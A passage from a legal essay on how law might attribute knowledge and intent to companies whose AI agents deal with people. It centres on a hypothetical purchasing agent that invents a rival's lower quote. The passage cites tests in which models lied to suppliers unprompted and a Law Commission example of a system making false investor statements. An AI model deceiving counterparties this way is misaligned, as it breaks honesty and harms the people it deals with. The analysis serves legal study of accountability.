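Diamantis's remedy draws on the extended mind thesis, which Chalmers developed with the philosopher Andy Clark. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, as other people consult their memories. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, and that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. Diamantis proposes that the law should sometimes likewise treat a company as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide.

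In the purchasing case, this would let the supplier establish the wholesaler's knowledge and intent. If the real price was in the text the agent was using, the wholesaler would have known it. If the agent invented a lower price to get a discount, the wholesaler would have intended the supplier to believe it. The wholesaler could not blame the software as a separate wrongdoer, because the software would be part of the wholesaler's own mind.

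However, the purchasing agent isn't much like Otto's notebook. Otto wrote the entries and trusts them, whereas nobody at the wholesaler wrote the false quote or relied on it when making a decision. The analogy fits the records of the rival's price, which the staff consult all the time, much better than it fits a plan to deceive that existed only in one conversation. If the notebook wrote to strangers in Otto's name, he might well deny that it was part of his mind. A better defence of Diamantis's proposal is that a company should not escape liability by giving a clerk's job to a machine. This is a reason to treat the software's states as the company's, and it would hold even if Clark and Chalmers were wrong about Otto.

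Bant borrows the example of recipes and other mental aids from Diamantis, but she denies that automated tools are agents and says that code has no autonomy in its decisions. She therefore looks for the company's intention in the design, default settings and use of the whole system, while Diamantis's proposal also covers what the algorithm itself decides. The two approaches give much the same result for a simple program such as Robodebt, because anyone who reads the formula can see what it will do, but they can give different results for a language model. Nobody at the wholesaler wrote a rule telling the agent to invent quotes, and no default setting would reveal that it was going to do so.

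### Measuring what a company knows

*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) proposes that, roughly, a company knows a fact if it has a fast and reliable way to find it out. This test is meant to limit what counts as the company's knowledge. Counting everything on its servers seems to include far too much, because a large firm stores millions of emails that nobody will ever read again.

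Perrier calls each way of finding something out a pipeline. A typical one searches the company's documents, has a language model write an answer, and then checks it. The pipeline π has a score for a fact φ:

$$s_\pi(\varphi)=\frac{1}{1+\mathbb{E}[T_\pi]/\tau^*}\,(1-\varepsilon_\pi)$$

Here E[T_π] is the time or cost that the pipeline is expected to take, τ* is a reference time that depends on the context, and ε_π is the total error rate. The total error rate combines the errors of the three stages:

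$$\varepsilon_\pi = 1-(1-\varepsilon_{\text{search}})(1-\varepsilon_{\text{answer}})(1-\varepsilon_{\text{check}})$$

The main quantity, S(φ), is the score of the company's best pipeline. The company counts as knowing φ if S(φ) is at least a threshold θ, which could vary with the legal standard.

Suppose the wholesaler can look up the rival's price in two seconds, the reference time is ten seconds, and the three stages have error rates of 2, 3 and 5 per cent. The total error rate is about 9.7 per cent, and the score is 0.83 × 0.903, or about 0.75. With a threshold of 0.7, the wholesaler knows the price.

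Perrier connects the score to familiar legal categories. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a pipeline that scores highly enough, and constructive knowledge (what it ought to have known) if it could have run one but didn't. It is wilfully blind if it deliberately avoided an easy and reliable check, and reckless if it relied on a pipeline it knew was bad. This is a useful way to organise the evidence. If a manager had heard that purchasing agents invent quotes and refused to let anyone compare the outgoing messages with the price records, the speed and accuracy of that comparison would be important evidence of whether the refusal was wilful blindness.

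Perrier's test of the idea is less convincing. It compared two imaginary companies with the same 62 synthetic documents. ModernCorp used a modern search and a language model, while LegacyCorp used a slow keyword search. In two of the four tasks, LegacyCorp found everything it needed and made no errors, but it scored only about 0.63 because each search took about six seconds. The threshold was 0.7, so LegacyCorp counted as not knowing what it had correctly found. The scores imply a reference time of ten seconds. With that setting, a company whose search is always right counts as knowing something if the search takes four seconds, but not if it takes five. A court could choose a longer reference time, but that choice would then determine the outcome of the case.

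The formula for total error also assumes that errors at different stages are independent, as Perrier acknowledges. They often won't be. If the search misses the rival's latest price list, the language model is more likely to make up a figure, and a check against the same incomplete documents is less likely to catch it.

A subtler problem is that a company could reduce what it officially knows by testing less. To be cautious, Perrier uses the highest error rate consistent with the test results. If the wholesaler tries its two-second lookup on 100 past questions and gets every answer right, the true error rate could still be as high as 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and the cautious score is 0.73. If it tries only 20 questions, the limit rises to 27 per cent and the score falls to 0.61. Perrier would answer that failing to test can itself be reckless or negligent, but a company accused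 of fraud would much rather be found negligent than be found to have actual knowledge.

The score also measures how well a company can find out about a fact, not whether the fact is true. Perrier overlooks this in an example about a medical device. A reliable monitoring system finds that the device fails too often, and Perrier describes the result as a low score for the claim that the device is safe. But a reliable system should have a high score whatever it finds. Knowing the rival's price isn't enough for fraud, which also requires intent, and the metric doesn't measure intent.

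### The wholesaler under each doctrine

The table applies each doctrine to the original case, in which the purchasing agent had the real price available but invented a lower one, without anyone at the wholesaler knowing. Most of the doctrines come from criminal law, so the table shows only whether each would attribute to the wholesaler the knowledge and intent that fraud usually requires.

| Doctrine | Does the wholesaler have the state of mind? | What could change the answer |
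|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior | No, because no employee had it | A clerk approves the message knowing it is false |
| Identification doctrine | No | A director with full control of purchasing knows of the lie |
| Senior manager test | No | A senior manager commits the fraud |
| Failure to prevent fraud | Not needed, but there is no underlying fraud by a person | An employee or contractor commits fraud for the wholesaler's benefit |
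| Collective knowledge | No, because nobody saw the message | Different employees see the real price and the message, though intent is still missing |
| Corporate culture | Probably not | The purchasing department tolerates invented quotes |
| Systems Intentionality | It intends to press suppliers for discounts, but probably not to lie | The lies continue after complaints and nobody adds a check |
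| Diamantis's extended mind | Yes, if the software's states count as knowledge and intent | The software made an honest mistake |
| Perrier's metric | It could have known the price, but intent is missing | Staff run a check that exposes the lie |

Only Diamantis's proposal would clearly make the wholesaler liable after a single lie. It relies on what the software agent knew and intended, so the supplier has to prove that the agent was lying, not mistaken. Judges would also have to decide whether quasi-knowledge is enough.

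Systems Intentionality avoids these questions, but it takes longer to work. After one false message, the wholesaler can argue that its system malfunctioned, as the cook's food processor might. It would need evidence, but it might well succeed if its managers had tested the agent and found nothing. Once several suppliers have complained and the wholesaler has changed nothing, inventing quotes is part of how it buys soft drinks, whatever the software intended, if anything. A supplier deceived at that stage has a much better case than the first one did.

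## Whose state of mind counts when software deals with people

Most rules that give a company a state of mind start from a guilty person inside it. Civil courts have also decided cases where there was no such person, because two computers made the deal or a clerk approved payments without thinking about what the paperwork meant. They have usually asked what the people who set up the process knew or expected. How well this works depends on how much of the system's behaviour those people chose.

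### Contracts that no human reviewed

American law settled early that software can bind the business using it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts or responds to messages without review by an individual. Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or what terms they had reached. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, courts cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

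A contract still requires an intention to agree. According to the model law's official commentary, that intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". The wholesaler intends to be bound by its purchasing agent's orders because it set the agent up and let it place them. This hardly needs a legal fiction, because the test, as in the sale of Zehmer's farm, is what the other side could reasonably conclude. A supplier who receives an order can reasonably conclude that the wholesaler wants the goods. The drafters thought of electronic agents as tools without a will of their own, but they foresaw that AI might one day learn from experience and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

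These statutes determine whether a contract exists, but not whether one side took unfair advantage of the other, which often depends on what somebody knew.

### The ten-bitcoin price

The leading case on that question is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the market-making orders on it, using a program that read prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, so the program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders. Over the next six days the exchange ran out of offers. Its software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed the cryptocurrency ether might be unable to repay it, and bought ether for them at the best price available.

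That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software had offered to sell ether for ten bitcoins each. The customers paid roughly 250 times the market rate, which was about 0.04 bitcoins. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

The judges agreed that the two programs had made contracts, although nobody on either side knew about them at the time. They compared the trades to buying a ticket from a machine in a car park, where the owner makes an offer by setting up the machine and the driver accepts by inserting money. Quoine's main defence was mistake, the rule that a party who knows the other side is mistaken about a term of the contract cannot hold them to it. In Singapore, it can be enough that the party ought to have known, if it also behaved unconscionably. But B2C2's staff were not watching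 when the trades went through, so the court had to decide whose knowledge to consider.

Four of the five judges looked to the programmer's state of mind. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written almost all of its trading software. Since the software could only do what he had programmed it to do, the majority traced its output back to his reasons. They asked whether he had set the ten-bitcoin price knowing, or when he ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to profit from such mistakes. They answered no to both questions. He had added the price mainly so that the software would have a figure to work with if the exchange ran out of offers, and to protect B2C2 if a trade happened then. The majority also thought that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

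Quoine therefore had to bear the loss, although the court left the amount for a later hearing. The majority attributed Boonen's actual state of mind, from the day he wrote the code onward, to B2C2, so it did not need to pretend that the software knew anything.

The commentators Low and Mik had pointed out that a trader who doesn't know that a contract is being made cannot know at that moment that the other side is mistaken. A rule that required knowledge at that moment would therefore protect everyone who trades by algorithm. The majority avoided this by counting what the programmer knew when writing the code, and also anything that the programmer or the person running the program learned before the contract was made. If Boonen, who wrote B2C2's code, had heard about Quoine's fault on 18 April and left his software running to profit from it, B2C2 could not have relied on the fact that he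 was innocent when he wrote the code.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought the majority had given the machines too much authority, and called computers "outworkers, not overlords". At 6.15 the morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", so he plainly realised something had gone wrong. Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what the computers were doing. Any such trader would have seen a fundamental error, and Quoine could have reversed the trades without harming B2C2 or anyone else. This test comes closer to a fiction, since it judges the contract by knowledge nobody had when the programs made it. Mance replied that contract law often judges people by what they must reasonably be taken to have understood, whatever they actually thought.

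### Trained systems

The trial judge in the same case had expected the law to develop further where a computer could "be said to have a mind of its own". The majority limited their reasoning to deterministic programs, defined as those that always give the same output for the same input. They then put this "another way", saying that such programs do only what the programmer intended and cannot develop new responses. These are different properties. With random sampling switched off, a language model can always give the same output for the same input, even though no programmer chose any of its replies. Boonen's knowledge was relevant because he had picked the ten-bitcoin price and could explain why, whereas nobody picked the eight-dollar price that the purchasing agent invented.

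It is also unclear who the purchasing agent's programmer would be. The trial judge said that the person who starts a kitchen blender knows what it is doing, but that with a trading program the relevant person is whoever caused it to work as it did. For the purchasing agent, the developer's engineers and the wholesaler's staff share that role. The engineers shaped the model's general behavior, but they work for a different company and have never heard of this supplier. The staff wrote the instruction to cut costs, but they don't know how the model will carry it out. Because Boonen was a director of B2C2, the court did not have to explain why an outside programmer's knowledge should count against the company that uses the program. In any case, neither the engineers nor the staff expected this lie, so on the majority's test the wholesaler did not know of it.

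The majority's approach works better once somebody has noticed a pattern. The majority did not expect programmers to foresee the exact details of a mistake, and asked instead about its type. By the same reasoning, a manager who knows that the agent invents rival quotes doesn't need to know which supplier will receive the next one. The knowledge of the person running the program also counts, so for a trained system the best evidence would usually be what the deployer learned from tests, complaints and message logs while it kept the system running. Bant's Systems Intentionality would use much of the same evidence, but the Singapore test still requires a real person who knew.

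Mance's test could help the first supplier too. An honest buyer who read the agent's message beside the rival's price list would see at once that the supplier had lowered its price because of a falsehood. However, Mance's remedy was to undo the trades, and the wholesaler has probably resold the drinks. Another difficulty is that the supplier was mistaken only about its reason for agreeing to the price, not about any term of its contract. The common law does not normally undo a contract for that kind of mistake unless somebody deceived the mistaken party, so the supplier would be back to arguing fraud.

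### When a system is deceived

The reliance that fraud requires can be hard to prove if the victim's side of the transaction was automatic as well.

Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, faced this problem in London. Between mid-2012 and mid-2015 it paid out about 12.1 billion kroner, or £1.4 billion, on 4,170 claims for refunds of dividend tax. Danish companies had to withhold tax of 27 per cent from each dividend, and some foreign investors, such as American pension funds, could claim it back. These claims came from "cum-ex" trading, in which a buyer agrees to buy shares on or before the day a company declares a dividend but receives them only after the date that determines who will be paid the dividend. None of the claims was valid. SKAT argued that the documents had misled it by representing that the claimants had owned the shares, received the dividends and had tax withheld.

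In the Commercial Court's *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025), Mr Justice Andrew Baker dismissed every claim on which liability was still in dispute. Sven Nielsen, the clerk who processed the refunds, handled up to 80 applications a day. He checked that the applicant had used the right form and attached a note crediting it with a dividend payment, that the figures agreed, and that there was evidence of its tax status in its home country. It was not his job to consider what the documents said about who owned the shares. The judge found that Nielsen had not relied on any of the alleged statements.

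SKAT could still have won by showing what the judge called "systemic reliance". Suppose an online form has a box for applicants to tick if they own the shares, and the software rejects any form without a tick. No human reads the forms. But if the designers required the tick because they wanted applicants to state that they owned the shares, they were relying in advance on those statements being true. Each automatic approval then completes that reliance. The designers' state of mind is what counts, so a court doesn't need the fiction that the software believed anything.

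SKAT's system consisted mostly of Nielsen and his checks, although *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Dechert, describes it as largely automated. The judgment still matters for software because the judge thought the same principle applied to a computer and to a clerk who only has to check that the boxes are ticked. The clerk's understanding of the form would be irrelevant, even if it was completely wrong.

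On the evidence, however, SKAT's designers had not relied on the statements either. SKAT called no witness who could explain first-hand why the system worked as it did. It depended instead on a legal presumption that a false statement likely to persuade someone did persuade them. The judge accepted that this presumption is strong, especially in cases of fraud, but the evidence overcame it:

- In 2006 a French company called BT Opera claimed more than half of all the tax on one Danish company's dividend, although another shareholder apparently owned 88.2 per cent of the shares. Officials discussed the problem and recognised that the usual documents did not reveal what trading lay behind a claim.
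- SKAT later made its form simpler, and no longer required the Danish company to certify that it had deducted the tax.
- In 2012 an official wrote "I dare not quantify our losses" from unjustified refunds.
- The disputed claims on Carlsberg's 2015 dividend came to 75 per cent of all the tax due on it.

The judge concluded that SKAT had paid even though it knew its documents did not contain the statements it later said had deceived it. Others had exploited its system without deceiving it. A private car park illustrates the difference. If the barrier opens when a driver presses a button marked "resident", a visitor who presses it deceives the owner, even if no attendant is watching, because the owner put the button there to let in people who say they live nearby. If the barrier opens for every car, a visitor who drives in may be trespassing but has not deceived anyone. Sanjay Shah, who devised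 much of the trading, made a similar point when he compared Denmark's system to a street sign with the words "please help yourself".

Dechert goes too far in warning that an inadequate automated system will be fatal to a fraud claim. It is no defence to fraud that the victim should have spotted the lie, and a system can check a fact even if it does so poorly. SKAT's poor controls mattered because they were evidence that SKAT was not checking these facts at all. Better evidence of reliance might not have saved the claim. The judge found that the documents mostly did not make the alleged statements, and that the people behind the scheme had not thought they were telling SKAT anything untrue, although some of them had been dishonest in other ways.

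Denmark bore the loss, except for what it has recovered. The Commercial Court awarded it about 2.45 billion kroner against one company that had already lost by default, and a New York jury awarded it $500 million against several other parties. SKAT got permission to appeal in January 2026, and the Court of Appeal is due to hear the case in March 2027.

Suppose the supplier in the purchasing case also uses software to set its prices. If the software is programmed to match any lower offer that a customer reports, systemic reliance is easy to show, because the rule makes sense only if the supplier expects those reports to be true. But if the software is a language model instructed only to win profitable orders, it might match the false quote without anyone having decided that quotes should matter. Repeated trials could show that it never lowers the price by that much unless it receives a quote.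 That would be good evidence that the lie caused the discount, but the judge in SKAT's case also asked why the designers had made the system respond as it did. The supplier would be in a stronger position if it had instructed the model to match genuine offers.

Two trained systems could therefore carry out what looks like an ordinary fraud, moving money from one company to the other, without anyone having committed or suffered fraud in law. The wholesaler's staff did not expect the lie, and the supplier's staff did not plan to rely on statements of that kind.

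### Defamation by chatbot

In defamation the victim is usually a third party who never dealt with the software. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI in 2023 after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint in a lawsuit. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that the summary falsely stated that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement. Walters's suit was apparently the first of its kind, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025).

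In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Spite is irrelevant. The Supreme Court adopted this rule in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), a case about errors in an advertisement the newspaper had printed. The paper's files contained stories that contradicted the advertisement, but the Court held that this did not prove the paper knew of the errors, because the knowledge had to belong to the people responsible for publishing the advertisement.

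This rule is awkward for claimants when a model writes the statement, because no person is responsible for the particular sentence. In May 2025 the Georgia court ended Walters's case without a trial, considering OpenAI's state of mind rather than ChatGPT's. OpenAI's law firm, Gibson Dunn, had argued that no evidence showed the company knew of or recklessly disregarded the risk that this user would receive a false answer. It had also argued that OpenAI was not even negligent, since it worked hard to reduce such errors and warned users about them. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads the ruling as implying that taking steps against false outputs always rules out actual malice.

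Clearing a developer of fault because it took general precautions and warned users about errors would be too generous. A company might take sensible precautions in general and still ignore a warning about one particular falsehood. Its disclaimers may help its defence, but they also show that it knows its model produces false answers. Walters's lawyers compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who prefaces every story by saying that it may not be true, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). But general awareness of errors is not the same as recklessness about a particular statement. Publishers that print corrections also know that they make errors, and that alone does not make them reckless about their next edition.

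The case is a weak guide to what future claimants will have to prove, because Walters's claim also failed for other reasons. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the summary as fact, and Walters did not show that the journalist had believed it. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Walters also admitted that the output had done him no damage.

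He had also never asked OpenAI to correct or retract the statement, which Georgia law requires before a claimant can recover punitive damages. Such a request could also give a court somebody whose knowledge it can examine, once a named employee has read the complaint and the evidence that the statement is false. If the model goes on repeating the statement and the company does nothing, actual malice becomes much easier to argue. This would do little to help a claimant whose reputation suffers from a single answer before anyone could complain.

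A business that sends a model's messages as its own may also have less protection than OpenAI had. Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing agent falsely tells a supplier that a rival wholesaler is about to go bankrupt, and the supplier stops giving the rival credit. The supplier has good reason to believe the claim because it came in an ordinary business email with no warning about AI. In most states, a rival that is not a public figure would need to prove only that the wholesaler was negligent. The wholesaler could then be liable for failing to check its agent's messages, regardless of what anyone at the company knew.

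### The gaps that remain

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper on the law of England and Wales, considers a case close to the supplier's. A company uses an AI system for all its communications with investors. The system learns that false statements about the company's products persuade more people to invest, so it makes them, and no employee reads the messages before they go out. The Financial Services Act 2012 makes it a crime to make such statements knowingly or recklessly in order to persuade someone to invest. The Law Commission doubts that a prosecutor could prove either state of mind. The company did not know about any particular statement, and it may not have foreseen that the system would make false ones.

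Knowledge still seems difficult to establish, but recklessness is becoming less so. When the paper appeared in July 2025, it was easier to call such lies unforeseen than it is now, after Andon Labs's vending-machine tests. A director who has never heard of such tests may still escape liability. Ayres and Balkin would avoid rewarding that ignorance by relying on objective standards. The Law Commission's example also assumes that the company "made" the system's statements, which a defendant might dispute.

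The Law Commission points out that some gaps may be acceptable, since people and companies already cause plenty of harm for which nobody is liable. It suggests asking whether a gap defeats the law's purpose in imposing liability. In the investment case it probably does, because the offence exists to protect investors from false statements, and the company would keep the money those statements brought in. It is much less obvious that someone should be punished if an AI system makes an honest error that benefits nobody.

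What people knew is also harder to prove with a modern AI system. In the Singapore case, one man had written the software, and the trial judge could hear him explain why he chose the price and decide whether to believe him. A modern system may involve a model developer, a firm that provides training data, another that adapts the model and a business that uses it, possibly in several countries. The Law Commission warns that finding out why such a system produced a given output may take expensive expert evidence, and that trade secrets may prevent access to the necessary records. The supplier would have to establish what people at several companies knew about the purchasing agent.

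## Treating the system as intending and its principal as liable

The supplier's fraud claim fails if it depends on what people knew, because nobody at the wholesaler or the developer knew about the false quote. Several legal scholars would let a court treat the software purchasing agent as having intended to deceive the supplier, and then hold the wholesaler liable as the agent's principal.

### Presuming that programs intend what they do

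Ayres and Balkin think that AI programs have no intentions, but that courts can act as if they did. They argue that courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Courts should also hold the people behind the program, rather than the program itself, liable under objective standards. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human being, a court dealing with a program would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used it acted reasonably.

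They add that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with software. A firm that lets software manage its clients' savings, for example, should owe them the same high standard of care as a firm with human advisers.

The presumption helps the supplier prove intent, but not the knowledge or recklessness that fraud also requires. A false quote foreseeably leads a supplier to lower its price, so a court would presume that the purchasing agent intended that result. But an agent that had honestly misread an old email would intend the same result.

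A different problem with the reasonableness test is that it could let the wholesaler reduce its liability by replacing a human agent with software, which Ayres and Balkin want to prevent. If the wholesaler chose, instructed and supervised its software agent carefully, it would owe the supplier nothing, although it would very likely have been liable for a clerk's fraud however carefully it had supervised the clerk. Ayres and Balkin also say that people who use AI should be responsible when its risks materialise, much as principals are for their agents. That would remove the conflict with their aim, but it is closer to strict liability than to negligence.

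### Whose liberty a subjective test protects

Ayres and Balkin argue that a program's user should face an objective standard, even though the law sometimes requires proof of what a human defendant actually thought. They say that requiring such proof protects people's liberty to speak. A program has no political liberty, and fear of a lawsuit doesn't silence it. To the objection that listeners may have an interest in hearing what programs produce, they reply that a court doesn't excuse someone who knowingly defames a politician just because the public wanted to listen.

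The threat of liability cannot deter a program, but it can deter the people who make and use it. A developer that is liable for every unreasonable error about a public figure might train its model to refuse questions about politicians. Ayres and Balkin would accept some of this caution. They compare a model that falsely accuses people of crimes to a defectively designed product, and would require its makers to choose training material carefully, test the model, filter its output and warn users. Ordinary defamation law would mostly still apply to people who publish what a model writes.

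The purchasing case involves little liberty to protect, because public debate is not harmed if the wholesaler becomes nervous about mentioning rivals' prices that nobody has checked.

### Three layers and five factors

Gervais and Nay distinguish legal status from attribution and add a third layer, governance, which covers liability schemes, regulation and insurance. A court could treat the purchasing agent's lie as intentional under fraud law without giving the agent any legal status, and a legislature could separately require wholesalers to insure against such lies.

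For attribution, they propose five factors that a court should weigh. The table applies them to the purchasing agent.

| Factor | What it covers | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The system chooses its own methods | Yes, since the wholesaler only told it to cut costs |
| Goal persistence | It adapts to obstacles and keeps going | Yes, if it invents a quote after a refusal |
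| Inducement of reliance | Its design leads people to trust it | Partly, because it writes like an ordinary buyer |
| Opacity | Nobody can fully reconstruct why it acted | Yes, though records may show what information it had |
| Deployment context | It works in a high-risk field or with vulnerable people | No |

The answers would be the same if the agent had misread an email and honestly believed in the cheaper offer. The factors may help a court decide which systems to treat as capable of intentional conduct, but they can't identify a lie. Opacity is a reason to change the rules of proof, not evidence of intent. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could draw adverse inferences against a defendant who controls a system and can't explain what it did. This would help the supplier considerably, because the wholesaler holds the records.

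The argument relies on agency law to connect the software to the wholesaler. A principal who gives an agent a broad instruction, such as to negotiate the best available terms, bears the risk of how the agent uses its discretion. The more freedom the wholesaler gives its software, the harder it should be for the wholesaler to disown the result.

Gervais and Nay give three reasons why a court can find intent in software without treating it as a person. Attribution applies to one legal rule at a time, so software whose conduct counts as intentional in tort needn't be capable of committing a crime or making a contract in its own name. Responsibility stays with the principal, because the AI is "the means of attribution, not its target". And attribution gives the software no rights. These reasons are convincing as long as the principal has to pay. If a court found that the software had intended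 the fraud but did not hold the wholesaler liable, the software would be the only wrongdoer.

In criminal law, Gervais and Nay refuse to attribute guilt to software because it can't be meaningfully punished, deterred or shamed. They would rather prosecute people who recklessly deploy dangerous systems, and they suggest new endangerment offences that wouldn't require actual harm. They also argue that published experiments, including their own, make it harder for deployers to claim they didn't know how such systems behave. But unless there is evidence that a particular manager had read such an experiment or deliberately avoided finding out, its publication shows only that a reasonable manager would have been aware of the risk, which is negligence rather than recklessness.

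### A chatbot and a recommendation algorithm

Gervais and Nay find support in two American cases about harm to users. One of them, Garcia v. Character Technologies, followed the death by suicide of a fourteen-year-old boy who had become intensely attached to a chatbot. The complaint alleged that the chatbot failed to direct him to help when he wrote about suicide. The company replied that the chatbot was a neutral tool for users' own creative expression and that its output was protected speech. According to Gervais and Nay, the court refused in 2025 to end the case on these grounds and focused on how the company had designed the chatbot and whether it should have foreseen that users would become emotionally dependent.

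Anderson v. TikTok (2024) concerned a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to a user. Section 230, a federal statute, generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. As Gervais and Nay read the decision, the appeals court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expressive activity, so Section 230 didn't protect the company.

They conclude that courts are in effect imputing a system's behaviour to the company, but concede that neither court adopted a theory of machine intent. On their own account, the courts attributed conduct to the companies, not a state of mind, and neither decision settled whether the company had to pay. The claims in Garcia included negligence and product liability, which don't require intent. In the purchasing case, similar reasoning would make the false message the wholesaler's own statement, but wouldn't show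 that the wholesaler knew it was false.

Gervais and Nay also argue that a deliberate design can take the place of an intent to harm. If a company builds a chatbot to maximise the time people spend with it, and the chatbot does this by exploiting their loneliness, the harm comes from the design working as planned. The argument is good when the harm is hard to separate from the goal, but weaker for the wholesaler, because there are many honest ways to cut costs.

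### Agents that refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, focus more on preventing harm than on deciding who is liable for it. They argue that the law should require AI agents to be built to refuse illegal actions, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. A human official can refuse an unlawful order, and may face punishment for obeying it. An AI agent not built to refuse, which they call an "AI henchman", would make it easier for a government to abuse its power.

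They would make such agents "legal actors", which have duties and can breach them but need not have rights. We blame the stabber and not the knife, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Developers and users would remain responsible for making sure their agents follow the law.

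An agent can't be designed to obey a law against knowingly making false statements unless somebody decides what counts as knowing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a court might treat an agent as knowing any information it received for the task. The court could also weigh together the agent's instructions, its training, its written reasoning and what researchers find inside the model. They warn that the written reasoning may not accurately reflect how a model reached its answer.

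Under the rule about information, the purchasing agent would count as knowing the real price if it was in the text the agent was working from. This seems too generous to the supplier in some cases, because an agent that received a 400-page file with the price in a footnote might never have used that price.

Their simplest suggestion is to drop the state-of-mind requirement. Under the Model Penal Code, a person commits a deceptive business practice by making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property, if they know it is false or are reckless about it. For an AI agent, the test could instead be whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. They would give the machine version a separate name to avoid confusion with the human offence. A purchasing agent that had the real price would break this rule whether or not it has beliefs.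 But this is an objective standard, so a court using it would no longer need the fiction of machine intent.

### Functional equivalence

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that when a person and an AI system work together for a long time, each adapts to the other, and it can become impossible to say who contributed what. They propose that where reasonable records can't separate the contributions, the law should treat them as equivalent in allocating rights and responsibility. They call this principle functional equivalence, and stress that it doesn't give people and machines the same moral standing.

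In copyright, the person who directed the work would own all of it. In tort, Mukherjee and Chang want courts to place liability on whoever could best control the risk beforehand, rather than ask where the harm originated or treat a machine's lie like a human's. In high-risk fields, this could mean strict liability for developers and wider liability for the companies that use their systems. Companies that followed good practice in testing and monitoring could pay less. For common, smaller harms, Mukherjee and Chang suggest no-fault funds like the American scheme for vaccine injuries.

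The premise doesn't fit the purchasing case very well, because it is fairly clear that the wholesaler set the goal and the software came up with the lie. It would better fit a buyer who rewrites an email with a model until nobody can tell which of them introduced the eight-dollar figure. But that buyer would have sent the figure without knowing whether it was real, and might well be reckless.

Mukherjee and Chang also doubt that vicarious liability can apply to software. They point out that the American Law Institute's *Restatement* of agency law, on which Gervais and Nay rely, defines agency as a relationship between two persons. That is a fair objection to applying the rule as it stands. But American legislatures have let electronic agents bind businesses in contract without making the agents persons, and they could extend vicarious liability to software in the same way.

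Their example of a hiring agent that learns to discriminate suggests the fiction is sometimes unnecessary. American employers can already be liable if a vendor's software has a discriminatory effect, even if no one intended it.

### Whether strict liability would be enough

If the aim is to make the wholesaler pay, a court or legislature could simply make it strictly liable for false statements by its software. The table compares this with the alternatives, assuming the supplier can prove its case.

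| Rule | Agent lied, wholesaler careless | Agent lied, wholesaler careful | Agent honestly mistaken, wholesaler careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual fraud rule, with a human clerk as the agent | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Negligence | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Strict liability for false statements | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Strict liability with a defence of reasonable steps | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
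| Attributing the software's knowledge and intent to the wholesaler | Liable | Liable | Not liable |

Only attribution gives the same results as the rule for a human clerk. A careful wholesaler that switches from clerks to software can reduce its liability under negligence, but increases it under full strict liability. Ayres and Balkin mention a bill, introduced by two US senators in 2023, that would have combined strict liability for violations of securities law with a defence of reasonable steps. In the table, this gives the same results as negligence, although the defendant would presumably have to prove that it had taken those steps.

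If the law matches the human rule, the supplier has to prove that the software lied, which could take expert witnesses and many repeated trials of the software. Under strict liability, the supplier would only have to prove that the quote was false and that it relied on the quote. Making the wholesaler pay for an honest mistake is not obviously unfair. If the false quote lowered the price of 1,000 cases from ten dollars a case to eight, returning the $2,000 would leave the wholesaler no worse off than if it had paid the original price. For ordinary compensation, strict liability limited to the wholesaler's gain seems better than the fiction of machine intent.

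The law on animals is a useful precedent. As Gervais and Nay point out, courts don't attribute intent to animals but make their keepers liable. Keepers of wild animals are strictly liable for the harm the animals do, and keepers of domestic animals are if they knew that the animal was abnormally dangerous. Gervais and Nay think attributing intent suits AI systems better than animals, because people design AI systems to pursue goals. This makes it possible, though not necessary, to attribute intent to AI systems.

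The wholesaler's strict liability also depends on whether a purchasing agent is more like a dog or a tiger. If the agent is like a tiger, the wholesaler is liable from the first lie, but if it is like a dog, the wholesaler is liable for that lie only if it already knew that the agent was prone to lying. Models from three companies lied to suppliers in Andon Labs's tests without being told to, so the tiger seems closer, at least for agents instructed to maximise profit.

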